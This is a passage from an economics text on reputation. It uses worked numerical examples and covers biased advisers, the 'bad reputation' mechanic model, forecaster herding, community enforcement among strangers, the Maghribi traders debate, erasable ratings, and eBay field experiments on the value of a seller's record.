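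Another of Morris's cases, a financial adviser who may want to offload surplus stock, is easier to put into numbers. Suppose the investor who faced Sobel's enemy now faces this adviser, and again chooses a number from 0 (certain to fall) to 1 (certain to rise), with the same losses for being wrong. The investor thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who wants the investor to do well, or a salesman, who always wants the investor to buy. Rises and falls are equally likely, and the adviser's information is right three times in four. The friend reports it truthfully, and the salesman always predicts a rise.

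| Prediction | What the share then does | Chance that the analyst is a friend (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises | 43% |
| Rise | Falls | 20% |
| Fall | Rises or falls | 100% |

Even a correct prediction of a rise damages the analyst's reputation, because the salesman predicts every rise and the friend predicts only three in four.

Suppose there will be a second question, and the friend's information on the first points to a rise. Telling the truth moves the investor's choice from 0.25 to 0.58, which saves them 22 per cent of the first stake on average. But the investor then trusts the analyst less on the second question, which costs them about 1.9 per cent of the second stake. If the second stake is more than 12 times the first, a friend who wants only what is best for the investor will predict a fall.

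The investor can work out that friends often say "fall" whatever they know, and so learns little from hearing it. Predicting a rise then damages an analyst's reputation even more, so the salesman starts to say "fall" too. Morris proves that if the second question matters enough, the investor learns nothing from the first answer, either about the share or about the analyst.

With Sobel's enemy, a large second stake had the opposite effect and made the first answer completely reliable. The effects differ because the salesman wants the investor to buy, so a friend who honestly says "buy" looks like a salesman. Telling the truth never makes a friend look like Sobel's enemy, who wants the investor to be wrong.

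Morris lists other changes that would let the friend tell the truth. If the analyst's information were perfect, any wrong prediction would prove bias, and clients could treat every correct one as honest. If the analyst could later prove what the information had been, clients could punish lies directly. The problem also disappears in this example if some salesmen always want the investor to buy and others always want the investor to sell, because neither answer is then more suspicious than the other.

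The investor may still gain from keeping track of the analyst's answers, because a record can make a salesman tell the truth some of the time (deterrence) and help the investor recognise salesmen (selection). If the first question matters more than the second, the friend tells the truth, so the investor gets these benefits without distorting the friend's advice. The friend's advice suffers most on questions that are minor compared with those to come. A longer relationship doesn't reliably prevent this. Morris found cases without a last question in which even an extremely patient friend cannot give useful advice.

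### The mechanic who stops replacing engines

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market that concern for reputation destroys. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), give a short version of the argument.

A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, each equally likely, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one, and gets 0 by staying away. A well-meaning mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them.

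If each mechanic saw only one customer, this market would work well. A well-meaning mechanic would make the right repair, and the customer would gain 0.985 on average. With a visible record and a δ of 0.9, it collapses:

1. A crook replaces every engine and a well-meaning mechanic only half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. A single tune-up proves that the mechanic is not.
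2. Customers come only if the chance of a crook is at most two in three. After seven replacements and no tune-ups it is 56 per cent. An eighth would raise it to 72 per cent, and nobody would come again.
3. Suppose the eighth car does need an engine. Replacing it earns a well-meaning mechanic 1 today and nothing afterwards. A useless tune-up loses 2 today but wins every later customer, which is worth 9. The mechanic does the tune-up.
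4. The eighth customer foresees a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is wrong half the time and loses 0.5 on average, so the customer stays away, and would do so even if certain that the mechanic meant well.
5. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so a mechanic who has made six faces the same temptation, and the seventh customer stays away too. The argument runs back to the first customer, and nobody ever hires the mechanic.

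If the mechanic is less likely to be a crook, the argument still holds but takes more steps. Step 3 assumes that customers always come once they know the mechanic means well. Without that assumption, customers may come occasionally, but Ely and Välimäki show that a well-meaning mechanic's average profit still falls towards 0 as δ approaches 1.

Patience makes matters worse here, although it helped the parcel seller. A mechanic with a δ below 0.75 would replace the eighth engine and accept the loss of later business, so the first eight customers could rely on getting the right repair. A patient parcel seller protects a good name by packing carefully, as buyers want, but the mechanic can protect one only by doing a tune-up, which is sometimes the wrong repair.

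### What would save the mechanic

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified three features of the story that matter. First, customers can stay away, and then nobody learns anything more about the mechanic. Second, any way of working that would attract customers sometimes results in a new engine, which looks suspicious. Third, the mechanic can avoid that suspicious sign by doing something customers don't want.

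The harm disappears if enough mechanics are honest by nature and always make the right repair, whatever it does to their record. In the example, if at least one mechanic in three were like this, customers would come regardless of what the others did. A small chance of honesty is not enough, because it does not remove the others' temptation to escape suspicion with a needless tune-up. For a patient seller who packs in public, by contrast, a one-in-100 chance of honesty guaranteed a good profit, because each careful parcel was evidence of it. If crooks and mechanics who are honest by nature are both rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the crooks to make a difference.

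It would also help if customers could observe which repair the mechanic would make for each kind of car, because an honest replacement would then no longer look crooked. But Ely and colleagues found that telling customers how the repairs turned out does not help if that information is even slightly inaccurate, because an honest replacement can still look like a needless one.

If the mechanic can give the first customer money, which the crook never does, that can also solve the problem. A gift worth a little more than 0.5 brings that customer in even if the repair will be the wrong one half the time, and it shows everyone else that the mechanic is not a crook. A smaller gift changes nothing. The problem may also go away if the mechanic could suffer something worse than having no customers, because that threat can deter the needless tune-up.

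Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when customers as well as mechanics care about the future. In the story, the eighth customer refuses to pay for a test that would benefit only later customers, but the owner of a fleet of cars would benefit from it personally. If the owner's δ is also 0.9, a 44 per cent chance of finding a mechanic who will make the right repair on every later visit is worth a loss of 0.5 on the eighth. Because the owner will still come after seven replacements, a well-meaning mechanic can make the right repair on the first seven cars.

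A returning client isn't always enough, though. In *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert*, Min (2025) studied a recommender, such as a social media influencer, who either knows which products are good or knows nothing. Suppose half of all products are good, and the recommender earns 2 when a consumer buys a good one and loses 1 when they buy a bad one. An informed recommender recommends only good products, while an ignorant one would earn an average of 0.5 per purchase by recommending everything.

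If ignorant recommenders recommended everything, a single "don't buy this" would prove that the speaker was informed, and the consumer would follow every later recommendation. An ignorant recommender with a δ above two-thirds would therefore rather say "don't buy this" once and earn from later recommendations. But saying this earns nothing, so ignorant recommenders can't always do it. In the class of equilibria that Min studies, the consumer learns nothing from patient recommenders, however small the chance that the recommender is ignorant.

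An earlier version of the work, *Expert Recommender and Reputation Failure*, points out that the ignorant recommender spoils the market in its model, whereas the well-meaning mechanic does so in Ely and Välimäki's story. The market breaks down even if the informed recommender thinks only about the present. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, also studied a lasting relationship, with an expert who wants to keep the job whether able or not, and found that reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong".

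### Saying what everyone expects

An adviser whom nobody suspects of bias may still want to seem well informed. Wolitzky traces this problem to a 1990 article by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein on herding in financial markets. If everyone thinks asset A is probably the better buy, a good adviser will recommend it more often than a bad one, so recommending B suggests poor judgement.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert whom clients judge on both the forecast and the outcome. They found that the expert typically does not want to simply report what the evidence suggests, and that clients receive only part of what the expert knows. The same holds if experts have private information about how accurate they are.

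Suppose the economy grows in eight years out of ten and shrinks in the other two. Half of all economists have hunches about the coming year that are always right, while the hunches of the rest are no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the economists themselves, knows who belongs to which half.

An economist has a hunch that a recession is coming, which raises the chance of one from 20 to 43 per cent. Clients would want to know this, but growth is still more likely. If clients take forecasts at face value, a correct forecast raises the chance that the economist is good from 50 to 67 per cent, and a wrong one proves that the economist is not. Forecasting growth is therefore better for the economist's reputation.

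Clients who understand that economists hide hunches of recession treat a forecast of growth as uninformative, and still see a 50 per cent chance that the economist is good, whatever the economy does. Economists as a group gain nothing from hiding their hunches, because honest forecasting would also leave them with an average reputation of 50 per cent. With these numbers, an economist has a reason to report a hunch of recession honestly only if clients were initially less than 75 per cent sure of growth. Clients therefore miss warnings of the events they least expect.

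### A test with coloured balls

Researchers find it hard to tell from real forecasts whether experts do this, because they rarely know what the experts privately believed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) solved this problem by giving the "experts" their information in a laboratory at Bocconi University.

The experimenters used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core. The core, blue or orange, stood for what would happen, and the shell for the expert's hunch. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns, each holding ten balls. In the informative urn, each shell matched its core. In the uninformative urn, five shells were blue and five orange, and a shell's colour gave no clue to its core. In one treatment six of the ten balls in each urn had a blue core, and in the other eight did.

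A reporter saw only the shell and reported it as "blue" or "orange". Reporters had to report a blue shell truthfully but could lie about an orange one. An evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was more accurate.

The table shows the average estimate that a reporter with an orange shell can expect from a fully rational evaluator.

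| Blue cores | What the evaluator expects | If the reporter says "orange" | If the reporter says "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | Truthful reports | 44% | 22% |
| 6 in 10 | "Blue" every time | 44% | 50% |
| 8 in 10 | Truthful reports | 29% | 38% |
| 8 in 10 | "Blue" every time | 29% | 50% |

With eight blue cores, an adviser does better by lying, whatever the evaluator expects. With six, the adviser does better by being honest if the evaluator expects honesty and by lying if not, so either can be an equilibrium.

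Reporters often lied about orange shells, even with six blue cores, though they were more honest with six than with eight, as the theory predicts. They revealed less than theory predicts, whereas people usually reveal more in experiments on advisers who have a stake in the client's decision.

Evaluators ranked the combinations of report and core in the right order, but they did not learn how reporters' behaviour changed with the urns. A correct report of "blue" means less when reporters say "blue" regardless, so evaluators should have given accuracy less weight when there were eight blue cores, but they gave it more. Meloso and colleagues can explain this by assuming that evaluators mistook correct reports for honest ones and wrong reports for lies. This mistake reduced the gain from lying with eight blue cores, but not by enough to make reporters honest.

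The experimenters also replaced the evaluators with computers. With six blue cores, reporters learned to tell the truth when the computer treated every report as true. When the computer started neutral and learned from the reports it received, reporters behaved much as they did with human evaluators. This suggests that reporters with six blue cores lied partly because they did not expect evaluators to believe them.

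In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is very uncertain. Nunnari adds that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be. But with eight blue cores, a reporter judged on accuracy still does better by saying "blue", because blue is more likely. Judging on accuracy also would not fully protect Morris's analyst, who loses standing even after correctly predicting a rise.

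### Avoiding the test

Advisers can also protect a reputation by making sure that nobody finds out whether they were right. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, studied an expert who recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about the expert's judgement, or a risky one, which visibly succeeds or fails. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

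L / (L + G + b),

where L is what a failure would cost the expert's career, G is what a success would add to it, and b is any bonus for success.

Suppose a junior surgeon would gain 10 from a successful new treatment and lose 5 from a failed one, and so recommends it if it has at least a one in three chance of working. An eminent surgeon, who would gain only 2 and lose 10, recommends it only if the chance is at least 83 per cent. If a patient had a 60 per cent chance, the junior surgeon would recommend the treatment and the eminent one would not. A bonus of 18 for success would lower the eminent surgeon's threshold to one in three.

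This would explain why senior experts propose risky things less often but succeed more often when they do. The explanation depends on the penalty for failure growing relative to the reward for success as reputation grows. Otherwise, the pattern can reverse. Finding the pattern in real data would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because organisations are also more likely to act on a senior expert's advice, and the two effects would have to be separated first.

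In the next two models, even the adviser does not know their own ability. By Bayes' rule, a test leaves an adviser's reputation unchanged on average, so taking it is a gamble with no expected gain in reputation. An adviser who values each further rise in reputation less than the last would therefore rather not be tested.

Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Endogenous Vindication* (2026) uses this to show that making advice easier to act on can lead experts to give less of it. In the model, a client needs an expert's certificate to start a project, and then chooses how much effort to put in. Suppose that 90 per cent of the projects certified by able experts are sound, compared with 60 per cent for other experts, and that the client's expert is equally likely to be of either type. A sound project succeeds if the client puts in enough effort, and an unsound one always fails.

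| Chance that a sound project succeeds | Expert's reputation after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 44% |
| 90% | 60% | 29% |

A success is equally strong evidence about the expert in both rows, but a failure is harder to blame on the client when the client has worked hard. If effort becomes easier for clients, they work harder, and a failure does more damage to the expert's reputation. An expert who earns most of their income from other work may then permanently stop issuing certificates, even though every project has become more valuable. Cutting the fixed cost of starting a project doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change the client's effort.

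Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this reversal is possible for any discount factor, but not that it is common. It happens only if the expert cares a great deal about career income and dislikes risk. An expert indifferent to risk would release every certificate that clients were willing to use.

*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an adviser who also changes how later clients will test the advice. A technical adviser warns a series of project teams that their task is difficult. Each team can use the standard method, which fails if the warning is right and succeeds if it is wrong. Or it can pay more for an intensive method that always works and so reveals almost nothing about the adviser. A team can learn the standard method cheaply by watching the previous team, but only if that team used the standard method.

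In their numerical example, the adviser starts with a 31 per cent chance of being the able type. The first team tries the standard method and fails, which confirms the warning and raises the adviser's reputation to 36 per cent. At that reputation, a team that has learned the standard method would use it again, but a team that has not would choose the intensive one. The adviser therefore withholds the next project. The know-how is lost, and when the adviser proposes projects again, the next team uses the intensive method.

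If the know-how were kept during a postponement, the next team would run the same test and the delay would achieve nothing. Lashkery and Lukyanov show that the adviser would then prefer to go ahead at once. The withheld project was worth doing even after allowing for the immediate risk to the adviser's reputation, so the organisation loses a good project and learns less about its adviser.

After that, people learn about the adviser's judgement only from outside reviews, which happen at one opportunity in 100. If the adviser is the less able type, bad reviews eventually lower their reputation enough for teams to return to the standard method, but this takes 500 opportunities on average. That figure comes from numbers chosen to show that such an equilibrium exists, and the argument fails if teams can start the project without the adviser's approval.

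## Can a record discipline strangers who never meet twice?

In community enforcement, people other than the victim punish a cheat. This was easy for the parcel seller's buyers because they could all see the seller's record and lost nothing by staying away. It is harder when both sides can cheat, when news travels slowly, or when punishing a cheat looks like cheating.

Suppose the members of a club swap stamps by post. Each month the club pairs them at random, and both partners post their stamps at the same time, so either can send a worthless one. As in the prisoner's dilemma that Kreps and colleagues studied, each partner gains 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. A member who cheats an honest partner gains 1.5, and the honest partner loses 1. A member therefore gains 0.5 more by cheating than by being honest if the partner is honest, and 1 more if the partner cheats, so a member who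 thinks only of this month always cheats.

### Cheating that spreads

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that members of a club can keep each other honest even if each knows only what has happened to them. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who is cheated then cheats every later partner. Cheating therefore spreads from one partner to the next until the whole club cheats, including the first cheat's own future partners. Game theorists call this contagion, and the threat of it deters members from cheating.

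But the first cheat keeps finding honest partners while the cheating spreads. The number of cheats can at most double each month, so cheating takes at least ten months to reach everyone in a club of about 1,000. Even at that speed, members need a δ of at least 0.88 to stay honest. The minimum is 0.76 in a club of 32 and 0.94 in a club of a million, compared with 0.33 for two people who always swap with each other. In practice, clubs would need a higher δ, because cheats sometimes meet other cheats, which slows the spread.

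Members may also be reluctant to pass the cheating on, because a patient member who has just met a cheat might prefer to stay honest for a while to slow the spread. Ellison (1994) solved this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder. For example, the whole club might return to honesty whenever a public lottery produces a certain number. If the punishment is just severe enough to stop an honest member from cheating first, a member who has already met a cheat will join in, because more of the others are now cheating. The fresh starts also let cooperation survive a small amount of error, because one mistake no longer ends it for good.

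Even so, Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, considers these results too optimistic. He and Takuo Sugaya studied clubs in which each member has a small chance of being a commitment type who always cheats. However small that chance, and however patient the members, almost everyone cheats if the club is large enough. In a big club, nobody can tell 20 habitual cheats from 21, so a selfish member who joined them would gain from cheating every month and hardly change how anyone else behaved.

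Recognising faces does not help much if any two members rarely meet again. Each member observes one partner a month, so checking on 1,000 people takes about 1,000 months, and a punishment that far away deters nobody. If partners gossip, telling each other what they think of every other member, the amount of information grows with the size of the club, and patient members can cooperate again.

On a site with many millions of users, even gossip spreads too slowly to deter cheating. A cheat is very unlikely to meet anyone who has heard about them, even indirectly, soon enough to matter. Wolitzky concludes that people in such large populations must either deal with the same partners repeatedly or be able to look up a new partner's past.

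### What the record has to show

Suppose the club publishes only whether each member was honest in past swaps. Ann's next partner is Bob, whose record shows that he cheated. The club wants her to punish Bob by cheating him, but her own record will then show that she cheated.

Let P be the amount a member loses in later swaps because of a mark for cheating. To stop Ann from cheating honest partners, P must be at least 0.5. To make her willing to punish Bob, P must be at most 1, the amount she saves by cheating him. A penalty of 0.75 meets both conditions. But if an honest member lost only 0.25 to a cheat, P would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.25, which is impossible.

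*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) generalises this. If people gain at least as much from cheating an honest partner as from cheating a cheat, and records show only a person's own actions, then the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers what they are doing to any alternative is one where everyone always cheats.

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, had avoided the problem by giving up strict preferences. In that equilibrium, members gain exactly as much from honesty as from cheating, whatever has happened before, so they are willing to reward good records and punish bad ones. The explanation has the same weakness as Dellarocas's indifferent seller. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, adds that the equilibrium fails if looking up a partner's past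 costs even a tiny amount, because people who gain the same whatever they do have no reason to pay for the information.

When the gap between the two gains leaves room for a penalty, errors can still make bad records multiply, because every member who punishes a cheat also gets a mark. Clark and colleagues found that cooperation survives only if the gap is large enough, or if there is some gap and the temptation to cheat is small. In some cases it also needs members who are honest even with partners they know will cheat them, which prevents too many people from ending up with permanently bad records.

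A better solution is for the record to show what each partner did too, so that cheating an honest partner can count against Ann while cheating a cheat does not. Members in good standing are honest with each other and cheat those in bad standing, who regain good standing by accepting this for a while. In the stamp club, if records are always right, one month of punishment is enough at a δ of 0.5 or more, since a cheat gains 0.5 now and loses 1 next month. Clark and colleagues proved that such records can support cooperation when members stay a long time and errors are rare. The record does not need to show how the partner had treated earlier partners.

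eBay and Amazon Marketplace show users only how a person has behaved, while Airbnb also lets them look up the feedback that the person's past partners received.

Context matters less if people can punish a cheat by refusing to deal. Ann gains nothing by refusing to swap with an honest partner, so nobody has to know why she refused. For the same reason, the buyers' boycott of the parcel seller works even though nobody keeps a record of the buyers.

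A more detailed record can deter default less. Wolitzky describes a model of lending by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last 12 monthly loans. A borrower whose only default is 12 months old will have a clean record next month, so they have as much reason to repay as someone who never defaulted, and lenders lend to them. A default in the twelfth month therefore has no effect. The same reasoning then applies to the eleventh month, and so on, until no default stops a borrower from getting a loan. The threat works again if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the 12 months. They can't tell whose default is about to expire, so they refuse everyone who has one.

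The harm from missing information can depend on what is missing. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, used a model from biology in which people choose whether to give something up to help others. If observers miss half of all actions, the conditions for cooperation don't change, because each reputation then lasts twice as long and is worth twice as much. This holds only if the players, unlike the parcel seller, don't discount the future. But if people can't find out a partner's reputation half the time, and so treat half of all cheats well, cooperation requires help to be worth at least twice what the helper gives up.

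A visible record may not be enough in practice. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which letting players see a partner's past choices did not necessarily increase cooperation. The paper's estimates suggest that some players always cheated, like the habitual cheats in the stamp club.

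### The Maghribi traders

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, name the Maghribi traders and their overseas agents as a prominent example of cooperation. The traders were Jewish merchants who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal some of the money from sales or lie about the price. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the traders' business letters, which survived in a synagogue in Old Cairo, and published his account in articles from 1989 and 1993.

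According to Greif, the merchants told each other in letters how their agents behaved. They hired agents only from within the group, paid them enough to make the work worth keeping, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member. They did not hold it against an agent if he cheated a known cheat, a distinction the stamp club also needs to make. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

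Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that none of Greif's examples showed a closed coalition punishing cheats together. In their reading, the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and reputation mattered within loose networks of trusted associates, much as it did among European merchants of the time.

Greif replied in the same year that many of the cited court cases did not involve long-distance trade. Using counts from hundreds of documents, he argued that the courts played only a marginal part in controlling overseas agents.

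Both sides accept that a trader with a bad name could lose business, but they disagree about whether the threat worked without courts and whether it came from a defined group. The letters can't easily settle the first question, because effective courts and effective boycotts would both leave few quarrels to write about. Abun's case shows that people who had not lost money could join a boycott, but not how many other agents were honest for fear of one.

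Courts and reputation can also work together. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled the "law merchant", the private judges of medieval trade fairs. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other party has an unpaid fine. Only traders who have asked can sue if the deal goes wrong, which gives them a reason to pay for the information. The judge can't force anyone to pay a fine, but a trader who doesn't pay it will lose business with everyone who asks.

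### New names

All this assumes that a cheat can't escape a bad record by taking a new identity. Website users often can, although it was difficult for traders in Old Cairo.

Suppose members of the stamp club can leave and rejoin under a new name. If the club treats newcomers as well as everyone else, a member can cheat every month and rejoin before the next swap. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that a good deal of cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members.

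To see how large the dues must be, suppose that δ is 0.9 and that there are few newcomers, so their first partner is nearly always an established member. The club lets established members cheat some newcomers without getting a mark, and doesn't tell the newcomers which. Newcomers must still be honest in their first swap, and they will be if the club lets its members cheat at least 38.5 per cent of them. With a smaller share, a newcomer would gain by cheating, rejoining and risking the dues again. A share of 28 per cent would be enough to deter an established member.

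These dues are a loss to the club as well as to the newcomer, because each time a member cheats a newcomer, the newcomer ends up 2 worse off and the member gains only 0.5. Wolitzky notes that if people sometimes make mistakes, the ease of taking a new name limits how well everyone can do, however patient they are, and that dues come close to that limit.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging an entry fee, which allows the club to treat newcomers well but shuts out people who can't afford it. They also suggested giving each person a single pseudonym that they can never replace. Other members would not know who was behind the name, but a cheat could not get a second one.

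Dellarocas applies the same idea to a site that counts complaints, by starting every new seller with the worst possible record. A seller then gains nothing by returning under a new name, since no existing record is worse than a newcomer's. In his main example, where the site shows 30 ratings, starting with 30 negatives costs a newcomer about 267, or 14 per cent of what the business is worth with a clean record. If the site shows only the latest rating, the bad start costs just 8.90, so a short window suits a site where sellers can easily change names.

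### Erasing bad marks

A seller may also keep its name and remove the complaints. The 2024 version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* gives the example of restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad Yelp reviews. The bribes matter here only because they let sellers choose which ratings future buyers see.

If the parcel seller can erase any rating, trade collapses. A bad parcel never makes the record worse, because the seller can delete the rating. The only reason left to take care is to earn a good rating that makes the record more valuable. But a seller who already has the most valuable record possible can't improve it, and so skimps. Buyers foresee this and won't pay that seller. Since even the most valuable record is worth nothing, no record is worth earning, and no seller takes care.

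Pei (2025) proved a more general result in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*. In large populations where people meet at random, they almost never cooperate in any equilibrium if they can erase marks from their records and stay active long enough.

The stamp club shows why. Suppose that members give next month's swap a weight of 0.9 if they are still in the club. A member's record is always worth between 0 and 15, where 15 is the value of cheating an honest partner every month for ever. A member gives up at least 0.5 by being honest, and so will cheat and erase the mark unless an honest swap raises the value of the record by at least 0.56. The value can rise by that much at most 27 times. Someone who makes 30 swaps might be honest in most of them, but someone who makes 1,000 can be honest in less than 3 per cent.

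In most of the earlier models, a longer career made people behave better because they had more to lose. In this model, they can't lose what they have already earned, so a longer career only gives them more time to benefit from it without further effort.

Very short careers don't produce cooperation either, because people leave before they can enjoy a good record. Pei found that careers of intermediate length can sometimes produce it. In one such equilibrium, members are either juniors, who have no good marks, or seniors, who have at least one. Seniors cheat everyone. Juniors are always honest with seniors and sometimes honest with each other. Juniors accept being cheated because one good mark makes them seniors, and later juniors will be honest with them.

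Suppose a member gains 0.8 instead of 0.5 by cheating an honest partner, and loses 0.2 instead of 1 by being honest with a cheat. Suppose also that members give next month a weight of 0.99 if they stay. If they make five swaps on average, about 23 per cent of members are juniors, who are honest with each other about 35 per cent of the time. Overall, members are honest in about 19 per cent of their choices.

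If members made 1,000 swaps on average, about one in 1,000 would be a junior. Seniors would meet juniors so rarely that being a senior would be worth about 0.16, less than the 0.2 a member gives up to earn the good mark.

This equilibrium also requires that members give up less by being honest with a partner who cheats than with one who is honest. Otherwise juniors would be more willing to be honest with each other than with seniors. In the original stamp club, where the reverse holds, erasing marks ends cooperation however long careers last, at least in equilibria that survive small private differences in what people gain. Those same payoffs made cooperation possible with records of members' own actions when nobody could erase marks.

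Pei's results depend on partners seeing the marks that remain on someone's record but not how long that person has been active or how many marks they have erased. If a site showed how many ratings each seller had deleted, a seller could no longer keep a record unchanged by erasing the latest rating. The results also require that people can erase marks most of the time, though not always, and with little effort or expense.

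Adding false good marks does similar damage if the record is noisy. A newcomer can fake any record that an established member has, so a record can only lose value over time. People then cooperate only to avoid a loss, but noise sometimes causes that loss even when they cooperate, until they have nothing left to protect. Without noise, the threat of a permanent bad mark can still sustain full cooperation.

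Pei also considers a site that wipes some records at random, which turns old members into newcomers. If the site wiped one record in five each month, even someone who stayed for 1,000 months would go only about five months between fresh starts. Some cooperation can survive this, but the site can't reach full cooperation.

### One mark, shown once

A very small record can discipline strangers if nobody can tamper with it. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), each person acts only twice, first as a junior partner and then as a senior, and never meets the same person again. A junior who cheats an honest senior gets a mark, which only the junior's next partner sees. A junior who cheats a dishonest senior gets no mark, so this record includes the context that the stamp club's first record lacked.

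Some people are honest by nature and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The rest are selfish and always cheat when senior, because they have no future to protect. Each selfish person has a private loss, between 0 and 1, from being honest with a cheat. Selfish juniors with a small loss may be honest, because a clean record will let them cheat an honest junior later.

Suppose two honest partners each gain 1, and someone who cheats an honest partner gains 1.5. The share of selfish juniors who are honest with an unmarked senior then depends on how many people are honest by nature. It is zero if at most a third are, 41 per cent if 40 per cent are, and 100 per cent if at least half are.

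When the temptation is greater, expectations matter too. If cheating an honest partner gains 3 and 60 per cent of people are honest by nature, all selfish juniors are honest with unmarked seniors in one equilibrium and none are in another. People reach the first if they expect more than 24 per cent of selfish juniors to be honest, and the second if they expect less. If 65 per cent of people are honest by nature, this threshold falls to 6 per cent, so a few more honest people make the better equilibrium much easier to reach.

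Forgiveness weakens the incentive to be honest. In the example with a gain of 1.5 and 40 per cent honest by nature, if the club clears one mark in ten before the next partner sees it, the share of selfish juniors who are honest falls from 41 to 17 per cent. If it clears one in six, no selfish junior is honest.

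## Do buyers in online markets reward a good record?

A record can deter cheating only if a bad one costs the seller money, so we need to know whether buyers respond to ratings before asking whether sellers do. Buyers' responses are also easier to study, because researchers can see prices and sales but not sellers' effort.

Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, reports a broad consensus that sellers with more and better reviews sell more and at higher prices. The size of this reward is harder to establish, and deterrence depends on it.

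### One dealer under eight names

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the reward for a good record by having one dealer sell similar goods under both his established account and new ones. John Swanson, one of the researchers, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score of more than 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of similar lots, such as bundles of old Valentine's cards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under a new one.

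The researchers sold pairs of similar lots, one from an established account and one from a new account. The two lots in each pair had the same starting price, postage and kind of description, and went on sale two weeks apart so that bidders would not notice the pairing. Buyers got the same service from every account. With two pairs excluded because of a pricing mistake, the established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 per cent. Allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1 per cent more than a new one, or about $1.20 more on a typical $15 lot.

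The estimate is rough because it rests on only 198 pairs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to a little over 18 per cent. Some of the premium may also have come from Swanson's regular customers. People who had already rated him accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on his usual account, but only 11 per cent on the new ones. They may have remembered his service without looking at his score.

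In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods did not match the description. Swanson then put 35 more pairs of lots up for sale. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16. In 20 pairs the researchers could tell which account buyers would pay more, and in 11 of those it was the account with complaints.

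With so few sales, a modest penalty could easily go undetected. But the researchers' main explanation is that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay's listing page showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, which barely differed between the accounts. Buyers had to click to see more. Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) reports that, on a later version of eBay, fewer than 1 per cent of buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages.

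Buyers who didn't click missed a useful warning. Resnick and Zeckhauser had earlier examined eBay sales from one day in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with one previous complaint received a complaint on 2.5 per cent of sales, compared with 0.7 per cent for those with none.

### Why simple price comparisons mislead

Most earlier researchers had compared the prices that sellers with different ratings received. Resnick and colleagues list 15 such studies, and the results vary widely. In one, a third negative rating cut the price of collectible coins by 11 per cent. In another, golf clubs from sellers with more than 675 positive ratings fetched about $46 more than those from new sellers, a premium of over 10 per cent. Three studies found that positive ratings had no effect. Tadelis describes a study of Harley-Davidson Barbie dolls in which an extra point on the seller's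 score was associated with a price only 4 cents higher. The median doll sold for $275.

These comparisons can make a good record look more valuable than it is. Sellers with long records have had more practice at writing descriptions, answering questions and spelling the product's name correctly so that buyers' searches find it. They may also have better goods. A researcher who can't measure these differences will credit the ratings with sales that came from the seller's skill or goods.

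Ignoring unsold goods has the opposite effect, making a good record look less valuable than it is. Suppose two lots each have a minimum bid of $10. Buyers would pay an established seller $14 for the first and $11 for the second, but would pay a newcomer only $13 and $9. The established seller's record is worth an average of $1.50 a lot. The newcomer's second lot doesn't sell, however, because $9 is below the minimum. A researcher who looks only at completed sales sees an average price of $12.50 for the established seller and $13 for the newcomer, so the good record appears to lower the price.

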